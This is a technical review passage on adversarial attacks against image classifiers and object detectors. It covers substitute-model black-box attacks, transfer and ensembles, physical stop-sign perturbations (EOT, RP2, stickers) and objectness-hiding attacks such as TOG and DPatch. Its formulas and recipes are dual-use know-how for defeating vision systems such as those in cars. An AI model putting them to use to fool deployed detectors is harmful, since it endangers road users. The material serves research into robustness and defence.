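Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, considered an attacker with no large training set, who can only send images to a hidden classifier and read the labels that come back. The attacker starts with a small set of images, has the target label them, and trains a surrogate (which the researchers call a substitute) on the answers. The attacker then makes new images from the old ones, has the target label those too, and retrains. If $S_\rho$ is the set after $\rho$ rounds, $F$ the substitute and $\tilde{O}(x)$ the target's label for image $x$, the next set is

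$$S_{\rho+1} = \big\{x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(J_F[\tilde{O}(x)]\big) : x \in S_\rho\big\} \cup S_\rho$$

Here $J_F[\tilde{O}(x)]$ is the gradient of the substitute's score for that label with respect to the pixels, and $\lambda$ is the step size. This is the fast gradient sign step, used to create training images. Each new image lies in a direction in which the substitute's output changes quickly, where the substitute needs more labels to copy the target's boundary. The researchers also tried random noise as a source of new images, but substitutes trained that way failed to learn.

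Their first target was a digit classifier that MetaMind, an online machine-learning service, had trained automatically to an accuracy of 94.97%. They started the substitute from 150 MNIST test digits, and it reached 81.20% accuracy after six rounds. Fast gradient sign examples made for the substitute, with a step of 0.3, fooled the MetaMind classifier 84.24% of the time. The researchers then started again from 100 digits they had written by hand on a laptop trackpad. The new substitute was only 67.00% accurate, but examples made for it still fooled the MetaMind classifier 78.72% of the time.

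Papernot and colleagues also attacked a classifier they had trained to recognize 43 kinds of German traffic sign. Examples from three substitutes fooled it between 64.24% and 69.03% of the time. Those from the least accurate substitute, with an accuracy of 60.12%, worked as well as the others or better. A substitute doesn't have to be a good classifier as long as its decision boundaries are roughly where the target's are. Its design matters somewhat more than its accuracy. Against another digit classifier, nine substitute designs had transfer rates from 43.48% to 75.74%, and the best had the same design as the target. Papernot and colleagues describe the effect of design as limited, but a spread of 32 percentage points seems too large for that description.

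A second paper by Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), compared five kinds of digit classifier. More than 94% of examples transferred between logistic regression models, which are close to linear, even though each model was trained on a different 10,000 digits. The rate between deep networks was at least 49%. Examples made for other kinds of classifier fooled a deep network at most 38.27% of the time, whereas decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests, failed on up to 89.29%. Not all of these rates are comparable, because the attack on decision trees made much smaller changes than the others. A majority vote among all five classifiers still failed on up to 44.14% of the examples.

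With only 800 queries, the researchers built logistic regression substitutes whose adversarial examples fooled a classifier hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94% of the time. They found that Amazon's service also used logistic regression, which probably raised the success rate there. Examples from a deep neural network substitute built with the same number of queries fooled Amazon's classifier 87.44% of the time.

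In the tests on remote services, the researchers had uploaded the training data themselves, so they knew what the hidden model had learned from. A production car is also harder to query than a web service because it does not return a label for each image an attacker sends.

### Ensembles of surrogates

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) attacked networks without querying them, using photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. They chose 100 photographs that five networks (VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three versions of ResNet) all classified correctly. Examples designed to cause any misclassification in one network fooled another 61% to 95% of the time. The changes averaged about 23 of the 255 brightness steps, more than ten times the distortion in the AlexNet experiment. Changes of under 2 steps could fool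 the network they were made for but transferred poorly, as the smallest changes had on MNIST.

Targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, hardly transferred at all. Against another network, no more than 4% of the examples produced the chosen label, and larger changes did not help. Liu and colleagues therefore attacked several surrogates at once. If $p_i(l \mid x+\delta)$ is the probability that surrogate $i$ gives to the chosen label $l$, the attacker solves

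$$\min_{\delta}\ -\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,p_i(l \mid x+\delta)\Big) + \lambda\,\|\delta\|$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1 and $\lambda$ now sets the penalty on the size of the change. A weakness peculiar to one surrogate improves only one term of the sum, whereas a weakness common to all of them improves every term.

The researchers attacked four networks together and tested the result on the fifth. The fifth network gave the chosen label for 11% of the images when it was GoogLeNet, 24% when it was VGG-16, and 38% to 46% when it was a ResNet. The ResNets probably did worst because the four attacked networks always included the other two ResNets. When the goal was any wrong label, the ensemble attack fooled the fifth network at least 94% of the time, with a smaller average change of about 17 steps.

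Liu and colleagues then sent their targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. They knew nothing about its model or training data, and it used a different set of labels. They judged subjectively that 76% of the images made with an ensemble of networks received labels unrelated to their content, and 18% received labels close to the intended one. For images made with VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) later found that ensembles of ImageNet networks also improve attacks on classifiers for other kinds of image, including classifiers that identify car models.

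### Momentum and input variation

An attack that takes many small steps usually fools the surrogate more often than one that takes a single large step, but it can fit the surrogate's peculiarities so closely that it fails on other models. This is the same problem as overfitting, in which a network learns its training images too closely and fails on new ones. Two techniques for training networks can also help an attack transfer.

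One is momentum, which speeds up and steadies training. Instead of following only the latest gradient, the attacker keeps a running total $g$ of the gradients so far:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\,g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,\,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t,\,y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Here $\mu$ sets how much of the old total carries over to the next step, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its components' magnitudes keeps one unusually large gradient from dominating the total. Each pixel moves in the direction shared by most of the recent gradients, so a local irregularity in the surrogate's loss affects the result less. The attacker still keeps the total change within the budget $\epsilon$.

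The other is input variation, in which the attacker randomly resizes, shifts or pads the image before each gradient calculation, much as engineers vary training photographs to reduce overfitting. If $T_t$ is the random transformation at step $t$, the attacker follows the gradient of $J(T_t(x_t), y)$ instead of $J(x_t, y)$. A pattern that depends on an exact alignment with the surrogate's filters fails on most of the varied copies, so the steps favour patterns that still work after the image changes. This is similar to attacking many slightly different surrogates, but takes only the computation needed to attack one. Attackers can combine input variation with momentum and with an ensemble. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, cites later refinements, including ways to choose the variations automatically.

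### Boundaries that lie close together

The 2014 hypothesis that networks all resemble one linear classifier implies that their gradients should point in similar directions. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five networks on ImageNet were almost at right angles to one another, which is hard to reconcile with that hypothesis. But they also mapped all five networks' predictions on a plane through the space of images around a photograph of an anemone fish, and there the boundaries of the correct class lined up closely. Along VGG-16's gradient, the first wrong prediction from all three ResNets was "orange". VGG-16 also had a small region of wrong predictions near the original photograph that the other networks lacked, so a minimal attack on VGG-16 could end up there and fool no other network. The map covers a single photograph, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't prove that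 it holds in general.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how many perturbations at right angles to one another each raise the loss enough to change the label. If a fraction $a$ of the effect of a step along the gradient is enough, any step of the same length works when the cosine of its angle to the gradient is at least $a$. For directions at right angles to one another, the squares of these cosines add up to at most 1, so at most $1/a^2$ of the directions can work. If a fifth of the full effect is enough, up to 25 directions can work.

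On two fully connected MNIST networks, they found an average of 44 such directions for the network under attack, of which about 25 also fooled the second network. The changes were sizeable, with a Euclidean norm of 5, or about 0.18 per pixel. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. The two networks therefore shared a large region of errors, and an attacker did not need to hit one exact point in it. Convolutional networks, the type that most image detectors use, had far less in common. Of about 15 directions found for the first convolutional network, only about 2 also fooled the second.

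They also measured the distance between the decision boundaries of different MNIST models. The first network's boundary was an average of 1.64 from a digit in an adversarial direction, and the second network's boundary was an average of 0.32 from the first. The gap grew to 0.63 when the second network was adversarially trained. A perturbation of length 5 easily crosses both boundaries in either case.

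This helps to explain why, in the 2014 results, the adversarially trained maxout network misclassified 19.6% of examples made for the undefended network but only 17.9% of examples made directly against it. A direct attack with accurate gradients should do at least as well as an attack through a surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the apparent strength of such defences to gradient masking, in which training makes the gradients near an image unreliable but barely moves the decision boundary. An attacker with a surrogate avoids this problem by using the surrogate's gradients instead.

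Some attacks do not need a surrogate. To attack models that tell 3s from 7s, Tramèr and colleagues computed the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, then shifted each digit along that difference towards the other class. Most digits remained easy for a person to read. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network.

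### Predictive but brittle features

The class averages belong to the data and not to any one model, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* built a general account of transfer on the same idea. Here a feature is any function $h$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, it is useful if $h(x)$ tends to have the same sign as $y$. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, sets out the stricter test for a feature under attack:

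$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ y\,h(x+\delta)\Big]$$

A feature is robust if it still agrees with the label, on average, after an attacker has made the worst change allowed. Non-robust features help predict the label in unaltered images but fail this test. Training leads a network to use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that no person would notice. Two networks trained on similar data tend to learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features fools both.

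In the main experiment behind this account, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images whose labels look wrong to a person. They altered each image so that an existing network classified it as another class, chosen at random, and then labelled the image with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". Only the faint adversarial pattern now had any systematic connection with the label. The new network still worked on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, which suggests that the pattern contained real information about cats. In a second experiment, they used an adversarially trained network to build a set of images containing mainly robust features. Networks trained on this set in the usual way acquired some resistance to attack, according to the introduction by Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) to a set of replies, *A Discussion of Adversarial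 Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

Goh questioned how much the relabelled images prove. An adversarial perturbation towards "cat" might contain faint traces of features that people also use, and the new network could have learned from those. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, he estimated that such traces could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. That estimate leaves most of the accuracy unexplained, but the traces could account for more.

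In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that the account cannot cover every case. He constructed adversarial examples that exploit aberrations in one classifier rather than patterns in the data, so there is no reason to expect another network to share those aberrations.

Later critics have disputed what the brittle features are. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), many may be small parts of features that people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of the image collection. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges their usefulness. It argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

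### When transfer fails

Tramèr and colleagues built a case in which two vulnerable models do not share their weaknesses. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then altered two pixels in the centre of every image so that the pair had opposite signs in a 3 and matching signs in a 7. A quadratic model can use the sign of their product to tell the digits apart, but a linear model cannot. After the models were retrained on these images, flipping the signs of the two pixels fooled the quadratic model, and an ordinary gradient attack fooled the linear one. Neither attack worked on the other model, but combining the two perturbations fooled both. The example is artificial, and it is not clear how often models trained on real images rely on such different clues.

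A defender can also try to stop attacks from transferring. *PubDef* (2023) trains a classifier against examples made for publicly available models, assuming that attackers will use those models as surrogates. Its tests covered 264 transfer attacks, from 24 source models and 11 attack methods, and training on a few of them was enough to capture the region where the attacks lie. The assumption is less likely to hold if a company's detector resembles no public model or if an attacker trains a private surrogate.

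*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), a study of classifiers, returns to Nakkiran's distinction between examples that manipulate non-robust features and "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of trained weights. If that division is right, examples of the first kind should transfer to other models that have learned the same features, while bugs should mostly work only on the model they were made for. The superposition account from 2025 also suggests that some examples will transfer poorly, since networks that pack their features together differently should have different patterns of interference. This would also explain part of the advantage of ensembles, because a blind spot in one surrogate's weights is unlikely to recur in four others. A detector that withstands examples from a single surrogate may therefore have been tested mostly on bugs, and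 could still fail against examples from an ensemble.

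## 2016 to 2018: printed images, stop signs and the dispute over moving cars

In the transfer experiments, researchers sent altered image files to the target model without using a camera. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) was the first paper to test whether small perturbations survive being printed and photographed.

### Photographs of printed images

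For the 2016 paper "Adversarial examples in the physical world", Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio altered ImageNet photographs to fool Inception v3, a standard image classifier, and printed them on an office printer alongside the originals. They then photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light, with the camera pointed roughly straight at the paper. A program used QR codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photo and crop out each picture.

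The researchers compared three attacks: the fast gradient sign method; the basic iterative method, which repeats the first in steps of one brightness level; and a method that takes similar small steps towards the class the network considers least likely. For each attack they measured the destruction rate, which is the share of successful adversarial images that the network classifies correctly after they are printed and photographed. The table gives results for 102 randomly chosen images per test and lists the largest change allowed to any colour value, out of 255.

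| Attack | Largest change | Accuracy on files | Accuracy on photos | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Fast gradient sign | 2 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 61.1% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Basic iterative | 2 | 28.4% | 62.6% | 71.7% |
| Least likely class | 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
| Least likely class | 2 | 20.6% | 68.6% | 82.1% |

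For comparison, the network correctly classified between 66% and 80% of the photographed originals. At a budget of 16, the least-likely-class attack was by far the strongest on digital files, but it lost most of its effect when the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtle combinations of pixel values, which printing and photographing disturb. In separate digital tests, changing the brightness or contrast had little effect on the adversarial images, but blur, noise and JPEG compression could stop 80% to 90% of those made by iterative attacks from fooling the network.

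None of these attacks accounted for the printer or camera, so the researchers regarded their results as a lower bound. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) supports that view. It repeated the experiment with six images, but computed the attack's loss from predictions in the physical world instead of on the file. Accuracy fell to zero in many cases, with perturbation budgets of 2 to 16. Faint perturbations can therefore survive printing, at least when software crops and straightens the picture before classifying it.

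### The objection: distance changes the pattern

As a car approaches a sign, the sign grows larger in the camera image and its angle changes. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, published in July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued that these changes would defeat the attack. A perturbation that works at one distance would fail at most others, so the car would misread the sign in a few frames and read it correctly in the rest. A simple majority vote over recent frames would then be enough to identify the sign correctly.

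To test this, they took 100 photographs of stop signs, cropped them to the sign and altered them to fool YOLO by pushing all of its outputs towards zero. They printed the results on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to viewing a full-size sign from a few metres away. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by the iterative method. At 1.5 metres, the figures were 28% and 27%, and the destruction rate rose from 32% to 86%.

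The comparison at 1.5 metres is weak evidence because YOLO already missed 72% of the unaltered signs, which left few detections for the attack to prevent. The pattern also reversed when the fast gradient sign method was used to alter signs to fool a separate traffic-sign classifier. The detection rate fell from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres, but from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres, probably because that perturbation was coarser and easier to see from further away. Lu and colleagues therefore claimed only that each pattern works best at a particular distance.

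They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign, drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, and ran YOLO on two frames per second. YOLO detected the altered signs about as well as the unaltered prints. In one run it labelled an altered sign a sports ball, but only in two frames.

Each of these patterns came from a single picture and was not designed to work at more than one distance. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that their attack needlessly targeted outputs unrelated to the stop sign. They ended by asking whether anyone could make examples that were "adversarial for many or most viewing conditions". If not, they thought, adversarial examples might turn out to be a curiosity with little practical impact.

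### Averaging over viewing conditions

Two replies appeared before the end of the month. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), which builds the changing view into the search for the perturbation. If $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one and $y_t$ the label the attacker wants, the attacker solves

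$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_t \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\|_2\Big]$$

Here $t$ is one possible view of the image, such as a smaller, rotated and darker copy, and $T$ is the range of views from which the attacker draws at random. The first term rewards a high probability for the chosen label. The second penalizes visible change, measured in LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people perceive. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all views. A computer can't calculate that average exactly, so at each step it draws a new batch of views, averages their gradients and adjusts the image a little.

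Suppose an attacker wants a stop sign to pass for a speed limit sign at three distances. In this invented example, pattern A gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 at the nearest distance and 0.01 at the other two, while pattern B gives it 0.60 at all three. The average log probability is −3.07 for A and −0.51 for B, so the search selects B. An ordinary attack computed only for the nearest distance would select A, the kind of pattern Lu and colleagues had tested.

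In simulation, Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs and tested each under 1,000 random changes of size, angle, position, brightness and noise. On average, Inception v3 gave the chosen wrong label in 96.4% of the views. They then extended the method to three-dimensional objects by treating rendering as another transformation. They computed colourings for 200 combinations of object and chosen label, and the network gave the chosen label in 83.4% of views. They also 3D-printed two of the objects and took 100 photos of each from many sides. The network labelled a turtle "rifle" in 82% of its photos and a baseball "espresso" in 59%. It classified the turtle correctly in 2% and the baseball in 10%.

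This answered the question of angle convincingly, but not that of distance. For the printed objects, the simulated camera's distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a ratio of 1.2, whereas a car approaching a sign from 50 metres to 5 metres covers a ratio of 10. EOT can include a wider range, but Athalye and colleagues found that this generally requires a larger perturbation, and the method guarantees nothing outside the chosen range.

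### Stickers and printable colours

The second reply dealt with road signs. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, proposed robust physical perturbations (RP2). Like EOT, it averages over views, but it also uses real photographs of the sign taken at different distances and angles, because simulated changes can miss physical effects. The attacker solves

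$$\min_{\delta}\ \lambda\,\|M_x\cdot\delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

The last term is the average loss for the target label $y^*$ over the set of photographs $X^V$, and $T_i$ rotates and scales the perturbation to match the sign in photograph $x_i$. The mask $M_x$, like the one in the patch formula, keeps the perturbation off the background, because no one can repaint everything behind the sign along a car's whole approach. The mask can also be shaped like graffiti, which drivers tend to ignore. To place the mask, the researchers first computed a perturbation for the entire sign, with a penalty that concentrates it in a few places. They then put the mask over the places where the perturbation was strongest and recomputed the perturbation within the mask.

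NPS is the non-printability score, taken from earlier work on printed glasses that fool face recognition. If $R(\delta)$ is the set of colours in the pattern and $P$ the set that the printer can produce,

$$\mathrm{NPS} = \sum_{\hat p\in R(\delta)}\ \prod_{p'\in P}|\hat p-p'|$$

For each colour in the pattern, the score multiplies together that colour's distances from all the printable colours. If the colour is printable, one of those distances is zero, so the product is zero and the colour adds nothing to the penalty.

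Eykholt and colleagues tested the method on two traffic-sign classifiers they had trained, one mainly on American signs and one mainly on German signs. They counted a trial as a success only if the classifier gave the chosen speed limit and had correctly classified the unaltered sign from the same position. In stationary lab tests at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres), a full-size poster of a slightly faded stop sign fooled the American classifier every time. Stickers resembling abstract art also succeeded every time. Stickers resembling graffiti succeeded in 66.7% of trials, with all five failures at 10 feet or closer. Abstract stickers made for the German classifier succeeded in 80% of trials.

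The outdoor tests used video from a car that drove towards the sign from about 250 feet (76 metres) away at up to 20 mph. Every tenth frame was tested. The poster succeeded in 100% of these frames, while the abstract stickers succeeded in 84.8% against the American classifier and 87.5% against the German one. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a survey from January 2018, counted these results as evidence of a real-world threat.

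### Classifiers that never had to find the sign

Eykholt and colleagues had cropped each image by hand to the sign before classifying it. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same images and videos, and both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues gave no counts and considered the effect too strong to need significance tests.

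Careful cropping and resizing removes most of the effect of distance, since a sign 40 feet away then fills the classifier's input just as one 5 feet away does. A detector has to find the sign at an unknown position and scale, and its boxes are rarely exact, so the pattern lands in a different place within each candidate box. Lu and colleagues also pointed out that the classifiers worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, where fewer pixels may need to change, and that a detector can use the sign's surroundings as a clue.

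They also found the drive-by result puzzling. If errors occupy a tiny part of the space of images, it is unclear why they would line up so closely with changes in distance and angle. They thought it likelier that the cropping had removed those changes. The puzzle is less serious if adversarial examples fill broad regions, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued, but the criticism of the cropping was sound. When Eykholt and colleagues later tried less exact crops, the stickers produced the chosen label in an average of 70% of trials against the American classifier and 60% against the German one, and still caused some error in at least 90%.

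### Making every candidate box fail

A digital attack from March 2017 had already shown how to deal with many boxes at once. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, gave every region that the detector might classify its own wrong label and looked for one perturbation that would make all of them fail:

$$\arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta,\,t_n)\ne l_n \quad\text{for every } n$$

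Here $t_n$ is a candidate region, $l_n$ its correct class and $f_c$ the score for class $c$. The number of possible boxes in an image is roughly the square of the number of pixels, so the attack considers only those suggested by the detector's region proposal network. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, explains that each step works only on the regions the detector still classifies correctly, and that the final perturbation is the sum of all the steps.

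In December 2017, three of the four doubters published their own physical attack in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs, took five frames from each and matched the corners of the sign in every frame. Using the frames from 12 of the videos, they took the highest stop-sign score in each frame and searched for a single pattern that lowered the average of those scores. The search changed each colour value by one brightness level per step, over hundreds or thousands of steps.

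The attack worked on nearly all digital frames. With the three patterns, Faster R-CNN detected the sign in 1 of 110, 10 of 110 and 1 of 40 frames. They then printed the patterns, stuck them to a real stop sign and drove past. Faster R-CNN detected signs with the first two patterns in 65% and 43% of frames, compared with 58% and 48% for an ordinary sign nearby. Only the third pattern, which had by far the largest changes, had a clear effect. The sign carrying it was detected in 37% of frames, compared with 74% for the ordinary sign. The ordinary sign was smaller than the altered one and therefore harder to detect, so these comparisons probably understate the attacks' effect.

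With the third pattern, Faster R-CNN detected the altered sign in 16% of the far frames, 16% of the medium ones and 81% of the near ones. The attack therefore worked better at a distance than close up, although the July paper had expected distance to protect the car. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign mostly failed even on digital frames. Lu and colleagues concluded that detectors have some natural defence because they search for their own boxes, and that an attacker can overcome it only with large changes.

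They also halved the resolution of the frames and then restored it. The detector could then find every sign that had been hidden by a faint perturbation made for one image, but hardly any of those hidden by the large patterns. They suspected that faint perturbations work by adding up many tiny effects, as in the linear explanation, while the large patterns work because the network recognizes them as something else.

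Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, objected that the December pattern was hard even for people to see, because it blended into the trees behind it. They combined EOT with an attack on all of Faster R-CNN's region proposals. Leaving out a change of variable that keeps the colours valid, they solved

$$\min_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\,t\sim T}\Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L_i\big(M_t(x,x'),\,y'\big)\Big] + c\,\|x'-x_o\|_2^2$$

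$M_t$ places the altered sign $x'$ on a background photograph $x$ under the transformation $t$, $L_i$ is the loss for the target label $y'$ in region $i$, and $x_o$ is the original sign. Non-maximum suppression between the two stages has no gradient, so at each step Chen and colleagues ran the first stage, treated the surviving regions as fixed and followed only the second stage's gradient. They changed only the red part of the sign so people could still read the white letters. Their most conspicuous "person" pattern made Faster R-CNN label the sign a person in 87% of indoor photos taken from 5 to 40 feet away at angles of up to 60 degrees. They also report that their signs consistently fooled the detector in videos from a moving car.

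The group behind RP2 used a similar approach. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) describes a short video in which YOLO v2 detected a stickered stop sign only when the camera was close. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) explains the method and reports how well it worked. YOLO v2 produces 1,805 candidate boxes, five for each cell of a 19 by 19 grid. The attack lowers the highest stop-sign probability among them, because once that is below the detection threshold, all the others are too. In early trials the patterns failed as soon as the sign moved to another part of the image, so the researchers varied the sign's position and rotation at random while optimising the pattern. They also replaced the penalty on the size of the perturbation with one on differences between neighbouring pixels, because smoother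 patterns worked from further away.

They filmed the signs, starting from 30 feet (9 metres) away, until the signs were out of view. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector found no stop sign. The patterns were made for YOLO v2, so the results for Faster R-CNN measure how well they transfer to a different detector.

| Detector | Setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
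| YOLO v2 | Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

These rates include any frames in which the detector would also have missed an ordinary sign. Faster R-CNN also ran with a confidence threshold of 80%, which makes missed signs more likely. In a preliminary "appearing attack", stickers on a wall and a cupboard made YOLO v2 detect nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

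### Which part of the objection survived

Three groups built patterns that fooled detectors from a range of positions, all by averaging over views. Their results disproved the general claim, made in July 2017, that changing distance and angle would defeat physical attacks on detectors. The groups included most of the people who had made that claim.

The successful attacks of this period relied on large, visible changes, and later attacks have needed them too. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), attacks on sign detectors need large perturbations for the camera to pick them up, and these stand out on a sign with a uniform design. Patch attacks after 2018 are designed to use visible changes.

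The argument about majority voting also remained partly valid. Outdoors, both of the patterns made by Eykholt and colleagues hid the sign from YOLO v2 in most frames, which would defeat a vote, but Faster R-CNN still detected it in most frames. Detections must also come early enough for the car to stop. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop, but these recordings began 9 metres from the sign, so they do not show whether the detector would have found it in time. The December pattern could be more dangerous than its average suggests, because it worked at a distance and failed close up.

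*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raises a different objection. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes much less effort and expertise. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car already has to cope with missing ones. People can still read an adversarial sign, so they are less likely to report it than a missing one, but the car's other safeguards would apply in both cases. Eykholt and colleagues had tested the detector on its own and left open whether their signs could defeat a complete control system. In later simulations, stop-sign attacks did not make a car run the sign.

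## 2018 to 2026: attacks designed for detectors

From 2018 onwards, researchers designed attacks that target the parts only detectors have, first on single images and later on systems that combine several cameras. The stop-sign attacks had lowered the score of one class in every candidate box. Where a detector also scores objectness, the likelihood that a box contains any object, an attacker can hide an object of any class by lowering that score or make objects appear by raising it.

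### Gradient attacks on objectness

To train a detector, engineers hold the images fixed and adjust the weights until the output matches the labels. *TOG* reverses this. The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image until the output matches a list of the attacker's choosing. The objectness part of YOLOv3's training loss has two sums:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}}=-\sum_i \mathbb{1}_i\log\hat C_i,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{noobj}}=-\sum_i(1-\mathbb{1}_i)\log(1-\hat C_i)$$

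Here $\hat C_i$ is the objectness of candidate $i$, and $\mathbb{1}_i$ is 1 if that candidate should hold an object and 0 if it should not. Suppose the attacker wants an empty list. No candidate should then hold an object, so the first sum disappears, along with the losses for boxes and classes, and only the second sum remains. Chow and colleagues use it in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hide}}=-\sum_i\log(1-\hat C_i),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{appear}}=-\mathcal{L}_{\text{hide}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{mislabel}}=\mathcal{L}(x',O^*)$$

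In the mislabelling loss, $\mathcal{L}$ is the full training loss and $O^*$ is a copy of the correct output with the wrong class names. The boxes and objectness scores already match $O^*$, so nearly all of the gradient comes from the class loss. Whatever the goal, the attack repeats one step:

$$x'_{t+1}=\Pi_{x,\epsilon}\big[x'_t-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}\mathcal{L}(x'_t)\big)\big]$$

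This is the fast gradient sign step with a minus sign, because the attacker now wants a smaller loss. The projection $\Pi_{x,\epsilon}$ moves any colour value that has changed by more than the budget back to the limit. *TOG* takes up to ten steps of $\alpha=0.008$ within a budget of $\epsilon=0.031$, on a colour scale from 0 to 1.

In a hypothetical example, a hiding attack targets a stop sign covered by a single candidate, with an objectness of 0.90 and a stop-sign probability of 0.92. The network computes the objectness from a raw score $z$ of 2.2, using the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The slope of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{hide}}$ with respect to $z$ equals the objectness, so confident candidates influence the gradient far more than near-empty ones. If one red value in the image is 0.500 and raising it would raise the loss, the first step lowers it to 0.492. Every other colour value also moves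 by 0.008, up or down. Together, the changes lower $z$ by 1.2 (an invented figure), which reduces the objectness to 0.73 and the candidate's score from 0.83 to 0.67. If the next two steps have the same effect on $z$, the score falls to 0.41 and then to 0.18, below a threshold of 0.3. A fourth step would take the red value to 0.468, outside the budget, so the projection would return it to 0.469.

On PASCAL VOC, the hiding attack reduced YOLOv3's mAP to 0.31%. It reduced the mAP of SSD512, another one-stage detector, from 79.83% to 9.90%. *TOG* also includes a single perturbation that can be added to any image to hide objects. For a small version of YOLOv3, it took eight hours to compute and about a thousandth of a second to apply. It was weaker than perturbations made for each image, reducing mAP to 14.16% for the larger YOLOv3 and 46.17% for SSD512. Computing it requires the target's gradients,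 so it is a white-box attack by the usual definition, although *TOG* calls it black-box because the attacker needs no gradients when applying it.

Several earlier attacks worked only on detectors with a particular component. The 2017 attack by Xie and colleagues sets the overlap limit in the region proposal network to 0.90 so that more proposals survive, which makes sense only for a two-stage detector. Chow and colleagues' method works on both one-stage and two-stage detectors, but according to Zhou and colleagues, it cannot attack newer designs that have neither region proposals nor anchors (preset reference boxes). Zhou and colleagues' attack needs only the detector's final output, and part of its loss raises the background score. It reduced the mAP50 of Deformable DETR, a transformer detector, to 1.69% on COCO. Dropping region proposals or non-maximum suppression therefore does not protect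 a detector from an attacker who has its gradients.

### Patches on people and patches beside them

*DPatch* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) extended adversarial patches to object detection. Its patch is a small square that can be placed in a corner of the image, away from any object. The researchers trained it against both the class loss and the box loss so that the detector detects the patch and misses the real objects. They tested the patch only in image files, not in print.

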